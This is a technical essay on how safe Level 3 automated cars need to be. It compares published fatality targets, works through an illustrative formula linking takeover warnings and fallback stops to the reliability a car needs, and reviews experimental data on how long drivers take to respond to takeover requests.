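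None of this covers a car that misjudges the road even though all its parts work. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote that a vehicle can satisfy the standard for faults and "still crash into everyone and everything" because of bad decisions. Another standard, ISO 21448, deals with poor perception and judgement. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), it lets the maker choose a principle for deciding how much risk to accept, and lists a positive risk balance as one option.

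Integrity levels also depend heavily on the driver. Werling and colleagues explain that in a Level 2 lane-keeping system, a simple limiter can prevent a violent swerve, and the driver can correct a gentle drift. They suggest that one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours might then be acceptable. A Level 3 system can't rely on the driver's correction, so its sensors and software have to achieve the required integrity on their own.

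### Why the targets are so far apart

The table expresses the main targets in hours. Its last column converts crashes into deaths using the American ratio of about 170 police-reported crashes for each fatal one. The conversion is rough because automated cars may not have the same mix of minor and fatal crashes as human drivers.

| Target | What it counts | Hours between events | Rough hours between deaths |
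|---|---|---|---|
| American drivers in 2024, at 30 mph | Deaths | 2.8 million | 2.8 million |
| Footnote by the European Commission | Deaths | 10 million | 10 million |
| Illustrative BMW limit from Werling and colleagues, before the safety factor | Deaths the system causes in motorway jams | 100 million | 100 million |
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | Deaths | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Shashua's fleet argument, from Spencer | Crashes the car causes | 50 million | 8.5 billion |

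The strictest target allows about 850 times fewer deaths per hour than the most lenient. Part of the spread comes from the multiplier, which is 1 in the EU footnote and 1,000 in both of Mobileye's targets. The rest comes from what each author counts.

Mobileye's fleet target is one crash per 50 million hours, and its 2017 target is one death per billion hours. The fleet target counts crashes of every kind, most of which kill nobody, so once converted to deaths it is about eight times stricter. Three differences account for this. The 2017 paper overstates the human death rate nearly threefold. The fleet argument halves the human crash rate to allow for fault, and it assumes a speed of 20 mph instead of 30, which lowers the hourly rate by another third.

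A target can also be derived from one type of accident and applied to another. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), a paper with co-authors from Mobileye, proposes that automated cars should be 10 to 100 times better than a human driver, who has a severe accident every 100,000 hours. It therefore sets a target of 1 to 10 million hours between accidents, but counts collisions of any kind, not just severe ones. American drivers have a police-reported crash about every 18,000 hours at 30 mph, so meeting the target would be a 57-fold to 570-fold improvement.

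Some multipliers are guesses. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) starts from one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres and divides that rate by between 20 and 1,000. The divisor includes an allowance for accidents not caused by perception and a safety margin of 10 to 100 that the paper calls an ad hoc assumption.

A thousandfold improvement also makes sense only if crashes caused by other people are excluded. If half of all crashes are someone else's fault, as Shashua assumes, a car that never caused a crash but did nothing to avoid the others would still crash half as often as a human driver. To do much better than that when all crashes are counted, the car would also have to avoid crashes that other drivers would otherwise cause, which isn't always possible.

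None of these targets limits how often a Level 3 car may issue a takeover request.

### Better than human, or far better

*MTBF Model for AVs* quotes a minimum condition from Germany's transport ministry, which says that licensing automated systems is not justifiable unless they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". By that standard, a system that is somewhat safer than human drivers can go on the road.

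The arithmetic favours requiring a modest safety margin over waiting for a much larger one. A car ten times safer than human drivers would prevent 90% of the deaths they cause, and one a thousand times safer would prevent 99.9%. If a regulator holds back the first car until the second is ready, each year of delay loses that 90% reduction, and the second car's extra 9.9 percentage points take about nine years to make up for it. It would take longer still if makers improved the first car once it was on sale, as they probably would. Shashua conceded part of this argument when he wrote that a tenfold improvement across all cars would be a huge achievement for society.

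He argues for a larger margin because the manufacturer would be liable for the crashes. In an interview with Carrier Management (2024), an insurance publication, he said that nobody can blame a driver for an accident if the car had allowed them to work on a smartphone, so the system's mean time between failures has to be "much higher than human statistics". Conditional automation moves liability from many drivers, who each rarely crash, to a few manufacturers, who must answer for all the crashes. A manufacturer may reasonably want more safety than society needs before it accepts that liability, but this doesn't justify a regulator requiring it to wait.

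Public opinion is another argument for a large margin. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought society unlikely to tolerate deaths caused by machines, and Ciuffo and colleagues allow manufacturers to take into account the low acceptance of such crashes. If one shocking crash can force a whole fleet off the road, cars that are on average only slightly safer than human drivers may never save the lives they otherwise would. But neither text shows that the public wants a thousandfold margin rather than a tenfold one.

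Mobileye has since moved away from the thousandfold target. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) require a mean time between failures "at least as good as human statistics", together with the elimination of unreasonable risk. A few weeks later, Shashua said that the overall rate should be better than human (Driving Vision News, *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"*, 2025). On its safety methodology web page, Mobileye describes roughly the human rate as "a starting point" for regulators.

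The added condition deals with failures that an average hides. In their 2026 article, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a motorcyclist lying in the road after a fall. If a car encounters a fallen rider only once in a billion hours but hits the rider every time, the failure adds almost nothing to the death rate, so even a very strict limit on the average would allow it. Yet a million such cars, each driving an hour a day, would kill a fallen rider about every three years in a situation where a human driver would be expected to stop. This objection is stronger than the fleet argument because a larger margin on the average does not answer it, and the maker has to find and fix the failure itself.

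Driverless taxis give some idea of what is achievable. Waymo (2026) reports that over more than 170 million miles, its cars were in 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same conditions, regardless of fault, which is about a twelvefold improvement. For crashes with any injury, the reduction was 82%, or between fivefold and sixfold. These are too few miles to show much about deaths alone, since average American drivers would have had only about two in that distance. The data also come from Level 4 cars, not Level 3.

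Such results could raise the standard for everyone else. Another principle on the ISO 21448 list, known by its French initials GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as existing ones. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) gives a stronger version, in which the new system must be better than existing ones. If regulators counted automated cars already on the road as existing systems, being slightly better than a human would no longer be enough.

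For a Level 3 motorway car, a target of two to ten times safer than average drivers on the same roads seems easier to defend than either parity or a factor of a thousand. A factor of about two brings the car level with a sober, alert driver who keeps to the speed limit. The rest of the margin allows for errors in the estimate, as BMW's safety factor does. The interstate rate is 0.57 deaths per 100 million miles, so the limit would be between 0.06 and 0.29 deaths per 100 million miles, or one death in roughly 6 to 29 million hours at 60 mph.

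## How a warning changes the reliability a car needs

A target such as one death in ten million hours limits how often a car may kill someone, but not how often it may meet a situation it cannot handle. In a Level 3 car, most of these situations should end with the driver taking over. To turn the limit on deaths into a limit on these situations, an engineer has to determine how each one ends and count those that kill someone.

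Suppose the car comes to a closed lane. After a timely takeover request, the driver may steer round the closure safely, or take over and hit the barrier. If she doesn't respond, the fallback stop may work or fail. Without a request, the car hits the barrier unless she happens to notice it. Adding up the paths that end badly gives:

deaths per hour = *L* × *h* × [*c* × (*q* × *m* + (1 − *q*) × *b*) + (1 − *c*) × *u*]

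This is a simple model for illustration, not a published standard, and the values below are assumptions.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| *L* | Situations per hour that the system cannot handle | To be calculated |
| *h* | Chance that a situation kills someone if neither driver nor car rescues it | 0.01 |
| *c* | Warning coverage, the share of situations with a timely takeover request | Varies |
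| *q* | Chance that the driver has not taken over in time | 0.01 |
| *m* | Chance that the fallback stop fails | 0.1 |
| *b* | Chance that a driver who takes over does so badly | 0.001 |
| *u* | Chance that nobody rescues an unwarned failure | 1 |

The square brackets contain the chance that a situation is not rescued. With a warning, that chance is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00199, or about 1 in 500. Without one it is 1, because *u* = 1 assumes that a driver absorbed in a film never notices the problem herself. On these assumptions, a timely warning makes a situation about 500 times less likely to go unrescued.

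### Published versions of the same idea

The product *L* × *h* corresponds to the one in BMW's safety framework, which multiplies the rate of encounters by the chances of a system failure, a collision and an injury. Werling and colleagues use that form for brief hazards, such as a slower vehicle cutting in. Other hazards last for long stretches of driving, and the system can fail at any moment while they last. For these continuous hazards, they use a different product:

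injuries per hour = share of driving time in the situation × failures per hour in that situation × chance of a collision × chance of an injury

In a hypothetical example, a car spends a fifth of its time following lorries and, while following them, fails to brake properly once per million hours. If half of those failures cause a collision and one collision in ten is fatal, the death rate is 0.2 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.5 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one death per 100 million hours. In both forms, the first two factors multiply to give *L* and the last two give *h*.

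In BMW's case of the partly blocked lane, there is hardly time for a takeover request, so coverage is close to zero and the sensors have to detect the stopped vehicle. The system may miss it only once per 100 million hours of driving. Rain that sets in over several minutes leaves much more time, and Werling and colleagues' example system hands over to the driver when it rains.

Their framework has no separate term for the driver's response to a request. It assumes that the car monitors for extreme weather and broken components and responds with a handover or a stop, so these conditions hardly ever coincide with a hazard such as the blocked lane. In effect, a warning lowers the rate of dangerous situations. The formula above has separate terms for the driver and the stop, so an engineer can vary them.

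A closer precedent comes from satellite navigation. In *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles*, Reid, Neish and Manning (2022) calculate the risk of a Level 2 car like this:

fatal crashes per mile = share of failures that kill × (vehicle failures per mile + share the driver misses × system failures per mile)

They assume that a supervising driver misses 40% of the system's failures. In the formula above, this means that *c* is 0, because the driver has to spot failures without a warning, and *u* is 0.4. If the system on its own fails as often as a human driver does, about 1.6 times per million miles, the car and its supervisor together have about 4 fatal crashes per billion miles. The rate for American drivers in 2019 was 2.5 times as high.

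Reid and his co-authors borrowed from aviation the idea of giving the human some credit for catching faults. In an automatic landing in zero visibility, the pilot has no time to intervene, so the calculation gives the pilot no credit, and the landing system may fail only once per billion approaches. In a less automated approach, the pilot decides at a height of 60 metres whether to land. The calculation then assumes that the pilot misses one fault in four, and the permitted failure rate is one per 10 million approaches. The pilot's vigilance accounts for only a factor of four in that hundredfold difference, so the rest must come from other parts of the risk calculation.

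### A worked case

The target here is the European Union's indicative figure for driverless vehicles, one death per ten million hours, which also lies within the range that seemed defensible for a Level 3 motorway system. With *h* at 0.01, the formula reduces to:

hours between situations = 100,000 × chance that a situation goes unrescued

| Warning coverage | Chance that a situation goes unrescued | Minimum hours between situations | Hours between unwarned failures | Share of deaths from unwarned failures |
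|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100% |
| 90% | 0.102 | 10,200 | 102,000 | 98% |
| 99% | 0.0120 | 1,200 | 120,000 | 84% |
| 99.9% | 0.0030 | 300 | 300,000 | 33% |
| 100% | 0.0020 | 200 | No such failures | 0% |

A car that never warns its driver must not meet a situation it cannot handle more than once per 100,000 hours, which is five nines of reliability per hour. If it warns the driver of 99% of these situations (99% coverage), it can meet one every 1,200 hours, or about three nines, without killing more people.

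When the car can warn the driver, the strict target applies only to unwarned failures. These must occur at most once per 100,000 hours in every row, and the limit tightens as coverage rises, because the car meets far more situations and warned failures account for some of the permitted deaths.

Better coverage eventually stops helping much. Going from 99% to 99.9% lets the car meet situations four times as often, while going from 99.9% to perfect coverage adds only another 50%. At about 99.8%, warned and unwarned situations cause equal numbers of deaths. Above that level, most deaths come from drivers who respond late or badly and from stops that fail, so engineers should focus on those problems.

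A longer time budget lowers *q* and *b*, because a driver with more time is less likely to respond late or steer badly, and it may lower *m* a little by leaving more road for the stop. It doesn't help with failures that the car doesn't foresee. If extra seconds made both *q* and *b* ten times smaller, the minimum interval between situations would fall from 200 hours to 20 with perfect coverage, but only from 1,200 hours to 1,020 with 99% coverage, because most of the deaths at 99% coverage come from failures without a warning.

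Demanding more warning time can make the reliability requirement stricter, because coverage counts only timely requests. If a designer decides that drivers need 15 seconds instead of 8, a situation that the car detects 10 seconds ahead no longer counts as warned. Suppose this lowers coverage from 99% to 98%. Even if the drivers who get 15 seconds are ten times better on both counts, the car is now allowed to meet a situation only once per 2,000 hours, which is stricter than before.

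A maker can also raise coverage by having the car request a takeover whenever there is slight doubt that it can handle the situation. The formula leaves out the risk of unnecessary requests, each of which hands the car to somebody who may drive badly. If an unnecessary request were as risky as a genuine one, a car with 99.9% coverage could make about four unnecessary requests for each situation it cannot handle and still be safer than a car with 99% coverage that makes none. This assumption probably overstates the risk, since the road ahead is usually clear when a request is unnecessary. The calculation also ignores the possibility that drivers stop taking the requests seriously.

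### How much credit the driver deserves

The assumed values for the driver and the stop are optimistic. The table changes them one at a time and then all together.

| Assumption | Warned situations that go unrescued | Hours between situations at 99% coverage | Hours at perfect coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 1 in 500 | 1,200 | 200 |
| Drivers take over badly 1 time in 100 (*b* = 0.01) | 1 in 92 | 2,100 | 1,090 |
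| Drivers fail to respond 1 time in 10 (*q* = 0.1) | 1 in 92 | 2,100 | 1,090 |
| The fallback stop never works (*m* = 1) | 1 in 91 | 2,100 | 1,100 |
| All three | 1 in 9 | 11,800 | 10,900 |

Raising *b* from 0.001 to 0.01 nearly doubles the required interval at 99% coverage and makes it more than five times as long at perfect coverage. With *b* at 0.01, the car could meet situations less than twice as often at perfect coverage as at 99%. If all three pessimistic values hold, 99% coverage relaxes the original limit of 100,000 hours by a factor of only about 8, instead of 84.

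Chemical engineers have argued over a similar number for years. A plant alarm prevents an accident only if an operator responds correctly, so companies must decide how much protection to assume it provides. According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), some companies don't count on the alarm at all, while others assume it cuts the risk by a factor of up to 100. AIChE's *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* attributes the disagreement to the inherent unreliability of human behaviour.

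With the original values, the driver reduces the risk by a factor of 91 even without a fallback stop. That is close to the highest factor that chemical companies assume for an operator on duty at a control panel. There is little reason to assume that a driver watching a film would be more reliable than that operator, and a factor of ten seems a more cautious starting point until experiments on drivers justify a higher one.

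The fallback stop may also depend on the equipment that failed. A car with blinded cameras, for example, may have to use those same cameras to stop. Guidance from Purdue University on protecting chemical plants requires every safeguard to be independent of the original fault and of the other safeguards. If a control loop has failed, an engineer may not count a safeguard that uses equipment from the same loop. Under the same rule, a stop that relied on the blinded cameras would not count, and the row with *m* = 1 would apply.

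Stopping the car may not remove the danger either. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper on what happens after such stops, points out that a car that has completed the manoeuvre is not necessarily in an acceptable state. The danger depends on how often cars stop, how risky their positions are and how reliably somebody resolves the situation. A value for *m* should therefore include crashes in which another vehicle hits the stationary car.

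The value of *h* matters just as much, because the required interval is proportional to it. Reid and his co-authors use American statistics in which 1 crash in 172 is fatal, which is close to the assumed 0.01. BMW's illustrative figure for hitting a stopped vehicle is 1 in 10, which would raise every interval tenfold, to 12,000 hours at 99% coverage. Mobileye's target of one death per billion hours would raise every interval a hundredfold.

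### What counts as a situation

Existing driver assistance seems very far from one situation per 1,200 hours. *Active Driving Assistance* (2025), by the American motoring association AAA, reports a test of five cars with Level 2 traffic-jam systems in heavy traffic, in which a notable event occurred every 9 minutes on average, 8,000 times as often.

The comparison is unfair because few of those events would have killed anybody. AAA's *2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) lists 533 events, and the driver intervened in 451 of them. In 199 cases the system responded inadequately to another car cutting in, which could cause a crash. In 71 it failed to move off again after a stop, which mainly inconveniences the drivers behind. Each failure of either kind counts as one event, though *h* is far higher for a cut-in.

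The same problem arises with routine handovers. If a Level 3 car reaches the end of its permitted motorway every ten hours, it meets situations it cannot handle at 120 times the rate the worked case allows with 99% coverage. With *h* still at 0.01, the car would meet the target only if no more than 1 in 10,000 of these handovers went unrescued, compared with 1 in 500 in the worked case. That may be achievable, because the map shows the exit long in advance and the car can repeat its request, slow down and choose where to stop. But a single set of values cannot describe both a planned exit and a sudden sensor fault, so an engineer should apply the formula to each kind of situation separately and add up the deaths.

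### When the safeguards fail together

Multiplying *q* by *m* assumes that the driver failing to respond and the stop failing are independent events. A late request makes both more likely, because the driver has less time to respond and the car has less road to stop in.

Suppose that one request in ten comes late. After a late request, *q* is 0.055 and *m* is 0.55. After the other requests, *q* is 0.005 and *m* is 0.05. The averages are still 0.01 and 0.1, but the chance that the driver and the stop both fail rises from 0.001 to 0.00325. With perfect coverage, the required interval between situations rises from 200 hours to about 420.

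Werling and colleagues warn about shared causes of this kind. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop, so treating the two as unrelated understates the risk. A slippery road can also defeat a safeguard. If ice causes the steering to fail, the car may detect the fault and brake, but the ice also makes braking less effective.

Claims about redundant sensors depend on the same assumption. Weast calculated that two independent sensing systems that each fail once per 10,000 hours would fail together only once per 100 million hours. If one failure in a hundred had a cause that made both systems fail, they would fail together once per million hours, more often than his target of once per 10 million hours. Instead of full independence, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require only that the chance of two sensors failing together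 be no more than a fixed multiple of the product of their separate chances. In the example of late requests, that multiple is 3.25 for the driver and the stop. The multiple is hard to measure for real systems because reliable sensors rarely fail, and they fail together even more rarely.

Fog seems the obvious example of a cause that affects both car and driver. Fog, rain and snow all disturb cameras, lidar and radar, according to *SWEET*, a paper on simulating car sensors in fog. Culham (2012) wrote in *New ideas on how drivers perceive speed emerge from the fog* that statistics suggest fog doubles human drivers' risk of an accident.

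The evidence that fog slows a takeover is weaker. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, Peng, Chen and Chen (2022) had 30 people watch videos in a driving simulator while the car followed another vehicle at 80 km/h. They were then asked to take over, either in clear weather or in light fog with 140 metres of visibility. The fog had no significant effect on how quickly they responded or regained control. The results of earlier fog studies conflict with one another.

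That result doesn't rule out a shared cause. The vehicle ahead was at most about 90 metres away when the request came, so the drivers could see it even in the fog. The fog also didn't delay the request. On a real road, fog could hide a lane closure from the sensors until the car was close to it. The driver might then react as quickly as in clear weather and still run out of time. Fog probably does more harm by lowering coverage and delaying requests than by slowing the driver's response.

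### Averages over roads and fleets

Situations are more common on some roads than on others. If nothing else varied, an average value of *L* would still give the right number of deaths. But the average gives the wrong number if the roads with the most situations are also the ones where the car is worst at predicting them.

A hypothetical car spends 90% of its driving time on quiet motorway, where it meets a situation once per 10,000 hours and warns in 99.9% of cases. It spends the other 10% on stretches with frequent roadworks, where it meets one every 130 hours and warns in 90% of cases. The car causes 7.9 deaths per ten million hours, nearly all of them near roadworks. Yet it appears roughly to meet the target, because averaged over driving time it meets a situation about every 1,200 hours and has 99% coverage.

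The definition averages coverage over situations, so averaging it over hours of driving is a mistake. The correct average is only 91%, and with that figure the formula gives the right answer. The maker could improve the car most by keeping it off the stretches with roadworks, even though that would remove only a tenth of its driving time.

An average also doesn't show whether failures come all at once. If 100,000 cars each drive themselves for an hour a day and meet a situation every 1,200 hours on average, the fleet has about 83 a day, or 30,000 a year. If the fleet instead met no situations all year and then 30,000 in one evening, the average would be the same. On that evening, with *q* at 0.01, about 300 cars would try to stop in their lanes at nearly the same time. The value of *m* for one car stopping in flowing traffic would no longer apply, and the blocked roads could delay ambulances.

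*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* explains that statistical tests of safety often assume that failures occur independently and at a constant average rate. Cars running the same software can break both assumptions. More than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in Wuhan on the night of 31 March 2026, trapping some passengers for up to 90 minutes, according to *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), which cites the city's traffic police. Over the Fourth of July holiday, Waymo's cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, as Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*.

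All the cars in a fleet can also share a flaw without failing on the same night. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports that Waymo recalled cars because they could drive into closed construction lanes on motorways, soon after another recall over flooded roads. These are Level 4 cars with nobody at the wheel, but in a Level 3 fleet with the same flaw, each car that failed to recognise a closed lane would also fail to request a takeover. The fleet's coverage of that situation would be close to zero, however high its average coverage.

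## How long drivers take to respond

Drivers in experiments take an average of 2.72 seconds to take over from an automated car, according to *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019). This meta-analysis pools the results of 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average times, one for each set of conditions they tested, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

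Because the range is so wide, the overall average is little help to a car designer. The designer needs to know how long a driver watching a film on a motorway takes to respond, and how long the slowest of these drivers take. In the reliability formula, *q* is the chance that the driver has not taken over in time, so only slow responses add to it.

### How researchers time a takeover

Nearly all the experiments took place in driving simulators, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. In a simulator, the participant sits at a steering wheel in front of screens and reads, plays a game or watches the road while the software drives. The computer then issues a takeover request and records how the participant uses the wheel and pedals. Researchers can stage a near-crash this way without endangering anyone and repeat it exactly for the next participant. Experiments on test tracks use a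 real car but usually involve no other traffic. Public roads have traffic, but staging an emergency on them would be too dangerous.

Response time is normally measured from the takeover request. If the car makes no request, Zhang and colleagues measure from when the danger appears, for example when the car ahead brakes. They left out studies in which participants could see the obstacle before the request, because it is unclear whether those drivers responded to the obstacle or the request.

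Researchers disagree more about when to stop timing the response. They usually stop when the driver's hands reach the wheel or when the driver makes the first deliberate input, but some stop when the driver presses a button to switch the automation off. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that hands return to the wheel in about the same time whatever the situation, so that measure reveals little about how drivers cope with a difficult situation. Researchers who wait for a deliberate input usually identify it by steering and brake thresholds, but some measure the acceleration of the steering wheel instead, and others count any input at all.

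A threshold based on steering and braking ignores the accelerator, which many drivers press early. In *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Favarò, Eurich and colleagues put 40 people in a simulator and switched off the automation at 55 or 65 mph. Of these drivers, 78% accelerated and steered instead of braking. About a third of that group later wrongly remembered braking.

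The driver's first input is also only the start of a takeover. In the same experiment, drivers strayed out of their lane in 69% of cases, yet all but one participant described their takeover as successful. A paper by Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers may need about 15 seconds to regain control from a highly automated car and up to 40 seconds to stabilise it completely. A driver with a takeover time of 3 seconds may therefore still be struggling to control the car well into the takeover buffer.

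### Three ways to compare 129 studies

Zhang and colleagues first compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as drivers with and without a phone in their hands. Because everything else in the pair is the same, the difference shows cause and effect. However, each comparison uses only 4 to 17 studies.

The researchers then looked across all the studies for correlations between takeover time and 18 features of the experiments. This method uses far more data but can give misleading results. For example, experiments in advanced simulators tended to have older participants, so an apparent effect of age might come from the equipment or the type of test. Finally, they built a statistical model that estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant.

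The table gives the effects, in seconds, from the first and last of these methods. The model's figures start from a typical case, for which it predicts an average response time of 2.15 seconds. In this case, a Level 3 car sounds an alert in an urgent situation, no other traffic affects the driver's choice, and the driver is looking at something but has both hands free.

| Change in conditions | Difference within experiments | Difference in the model |
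|---|---|---|
| More time, or less urgency | +1.35 | +1.28 |
| Holding a device | +1.33 | +0.56 |
| Other traffic to deal with | +0.49 | +0.43 |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 | +0.20 |
| Alert with sound instead of one without | −1.41 | −0.51 |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 | Not included |

The correlations support the two largest effects, which are those of urgency and of holding a device. Takeover times averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent ones. They averaged 3.61 seconds when drivers held a device and 2.54 seconds when they did not.

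In the model, holding a device multiplies the average response time by 1.26, low urgency by 1.59 and other traffic by 1.20. If all three apply, the average rises from 2.15 seconds to about 5.2 seconds (2.15 × 1.26 × 1.59 × 1.20). Even for a typical driver, that is nearly twice the overall average of 2.72 seconds.

Many of the published times may be too short for drivers who have had no practice. Drivers responded about a second faster to their second takeover than to their first, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions. Many of the averages therefore include drivers who had just practiced. Drivers were also about half a second faster when they could predict a request, for example from the weather or because requests came at regular intervals. Someone who has owned a car for months before its first request has had no practice and can't predict the request.

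### Tasks that fill the hands

*Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time*, a meta-analysis of 42 papers, groups activities in an automated car by whether they occupy the eyes, ears, hands or mind. Zhang and colleagues found that visual tasks slowed drivers' responses a little, while listening and mental effort had no significant effect. Tapping a fixed screen also had no significant effect, but holding the device slowed responses.

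The likely reason is that a driver holding a tablet has to put it down before she can steer. In separate experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that moving the arms from the task to the controls took longer than noticing and understanding the request. They conclude that carmakers should not let drivers use handheld devices where a takeover could be urgent, and suggest a mounted display instead.

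A driver watching a film on the central screen has a slight advantage over one reading a book, because her hands are free and the car can stop the film when it issues the takeover request. In an experiment by Yoon and colleagues, summarised by Liang and colleagues, people watching a video took over in 1.88 to 2.42 seconds on average, depending on the type of alert. People in a phone conversation were slower with every type of alert, averaging 2.11 to 2.56 seconds.

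Drivers with their eyes closed took an average of 1.19 seconds longer to respond than alert drivers, though only a handful of studies tested this. Because these volunteers were only resting their eyes, the average is little help in estimating how long a driver who has fallen asleep would take.

### Traffic and age

Körber and colleagues tested the effects of traffic, age and a phone conversation together. Liang and colleagues list the experiment's average takeover times, in seconds, for drivers who had 7 seconds before a collision.

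| Vehicles per kilometre of lane | Younger, no task | Younger, on the phone | Older, no task | Older, on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 2.58 | 2.76 | 2.41 | 2.62 |
| 10 to 20 | 3.32 | 3.70 | 3.41 | 3.25 |
| 20 or more | 3.52 | 3.66 | 3.41 | 3.56 |

Traffic made by far the largest difference. Averaged over the four groups, drivers took about 0.8 seconds longer to respond in medium traffic than in light traffic, but only 0.1 seconds longer in heavy traffic than in medium. Unlike a driver in light traffic, one with cars alongside has to check the next lane before swerving. The phone conversation added about 0.15 seconds.

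A more recent meta-analysis of 51 studies found instead that takeover times fell by 10.8% with each step from free-flowing to heavy traffic, perhaps because drivers in busy traffic stay more alert. Both effects could be real. But the meta-analysis compares different studies, while Körber and colleagues varied the traffic within one experiment, so their result is better evidence of how traffic affects drivers when other conditions are the same.

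In the table, the older drivers were as quick as the younger ones. But in an experiment by Li and colleagues, where people were reading when a much less urgent request came, the younger group took 3.61 seconds on average and the older group 4.33. Zhang and colleagues compared age groups in six studies, several with gaps of more than 40 years between the groups' average ages, and found no consistent difference. In the simulator experiment by Favarò and colleagues, the drivers over 55 drifted least from their lane after taking over, and the response times did not justify an age limit.

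This is surprising because reactions generally slow with age. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers compensate by being more cautious, taking over promptly even when they don't have to, and by getting less absorbed in other tasks. If so, the results could change in an emergency that leaves too little time for caution to help. The studies also had few participants over 80, so a carmaker can't assume that the oldest owners will respond as quickly as everyone else.

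### Sounds, lights and vibrations

A purely visual alert is the worst choice, because a driver looking elsewhere may miss it. In the experiment by Favarò and colleagues, half the participants said they had not seen the takeover icon, although it appeared on a 10-inch screen in the middle of the dashboard. Those participants had to rely on the accompanying sound.

The size of the benefit from sound or vibration is less certain. In within-experiment comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, each cut response time by 1.41 seconds relative to a purely visual alert, but these comparisons rest on five studies or fewer. Yoon and colleagues found much smaller gains. Drivers watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual alert, 2.23 to a sound and 2.18 to a vibration. They took 1.88 seconds when a visual alert was combined with a vibration, and adding a sound gave no further improvement. The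 two sets of results may differ because of how easy the visual alerts were to see.

Whether drivers receive a request to take over matters more than the request's exact form. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded 0.58 seconds faster with a request than without one, and the meta-analysis of 51 studies found a 65% reduction in response time. The 65% figure seems too large to apply generally, but even the 0.58-second figure understates how much a request helps someone watching a film. This is because the comparison times drivers without a request from the moment the danger appears, and includes only those who noticed it and responded.

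### Drivers who have more time take more time

In one experiment, drivers saw a 60-second countdown to the end of automated driving and took over after 19.8 seconds on average, the longest average in the set compiled by Zhang and colleagues. In another experiment, drivers who had to brake for a bright red stop sign did so in 0.87 seconds. The drivers with the countdown could surely have taken over faster, but they had no reason to.

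Takeover time therefore depends on when drivers choose to respond as well as how fast they can. A driver with plenty of time checks her mirrors, adjusts her seat and finishes her sentence before she touches the wheel. Visual Expert, a website about drivers' reaction times, adds that events further in the future are less certain as well as less critical, which gives people another reason to wait.

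This makes it hard to work out a time budget from an experiment, because the budget used in the experiment affects how quickly drivers take over. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, a thesis by Eriksson, includes a review of 25 papers in which average takeover times rose from 1.14 seconds with a 3-second budget to 3.04 seconds with a 7-second one. An engineer who tested only one of these budgets might mistake the average takeover time for the time drivers need.

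However, drivers use only part of the extra time. The next table shows six experiments from the review by Liang and colleagues, identified by the speed of the car. The last column gives the increase in takeover time as a share of the extra time.

| Speed | Shortest budget | Takeover time | Longest budget | Takeover time | Share of extra time used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 5 s | 2.10 s | 7 s | 2.89 s | 40% |
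| 110 km/h | 4 s | 2.28 s | 8 s | 2.80 s | 13% |
| 97 km/h | 4 s | 1.75 s | 7 s | 1.79 s | 1% |
| 72 km/h | 4.5 s | 2.07 s | 7.5 s | 1.91 s | None |
| 64 km/h | 5 s | 2.05 s | 10 s | 2.60 s | 11% |
| 60 km/h | 3 s | 2.07 s | 15 s | 3.08 s | 8% |

In five of the six experiments, at least 87% of the extra time went into the takeover buffer. In the meta-analysis of 51 studies, takeover times also rose by only 1.8% for each extra second of budget. At that rate, ten more seconds would lengthen an average response of 2.72 seconds by only about half a second. An earlier request is therefore worthwhile, even though drivers respond to it more slowly.

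The same meta-analysis associates urgent requests with takeover times 37% longer, whereas all three methods used by Zhang and colleagues point to shorter times. Studies with urgent requests may have differed in other ways that slowed their drivers. The result from Zhang and colleagues is easier to believe because the experiments that varied the time budget directly mostly support it.

Across the 51 studies, shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and swerving, and with somewhat more crashes. A driver who grabs the wheel within a second may be panicking, so carmakers should not aim for the shortest possible takeover time.

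### Takeovers with no emergency

Most handovers in a Level 3 car should be routine, such as when a motorway exit is near, but experimenters long concentrated on emergencies. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied routine handovers by testing 26 people aged 20 to 52 in a simulator built around a Jaguar saloon. The car drove itself at 70 mph on a three-lane motorway in moderate traffic. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a symbol and a recorded voice asked the driver either to take over or to hand control back. Nothing blocked the road, and the researchers told participants to comply only when they felt it was safe.

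Drivers' median time to take over was 4.57 seconds when they had nothing else to do and 6.06 seconds when they were reading a magazine. Individual times ranged from 1.98 to 25.75 seconds, and the slowest was from a driver who wasn't reading.

Part of the delay came from the equipment, because drivers had to press a button on a tablet in the centre console to switch off the automation, which takes longer than nudging the wheel. But the experiment should otherwise have made drivers unusually quick, since they got about a dozen takeover requests in each drive and would have expected more.

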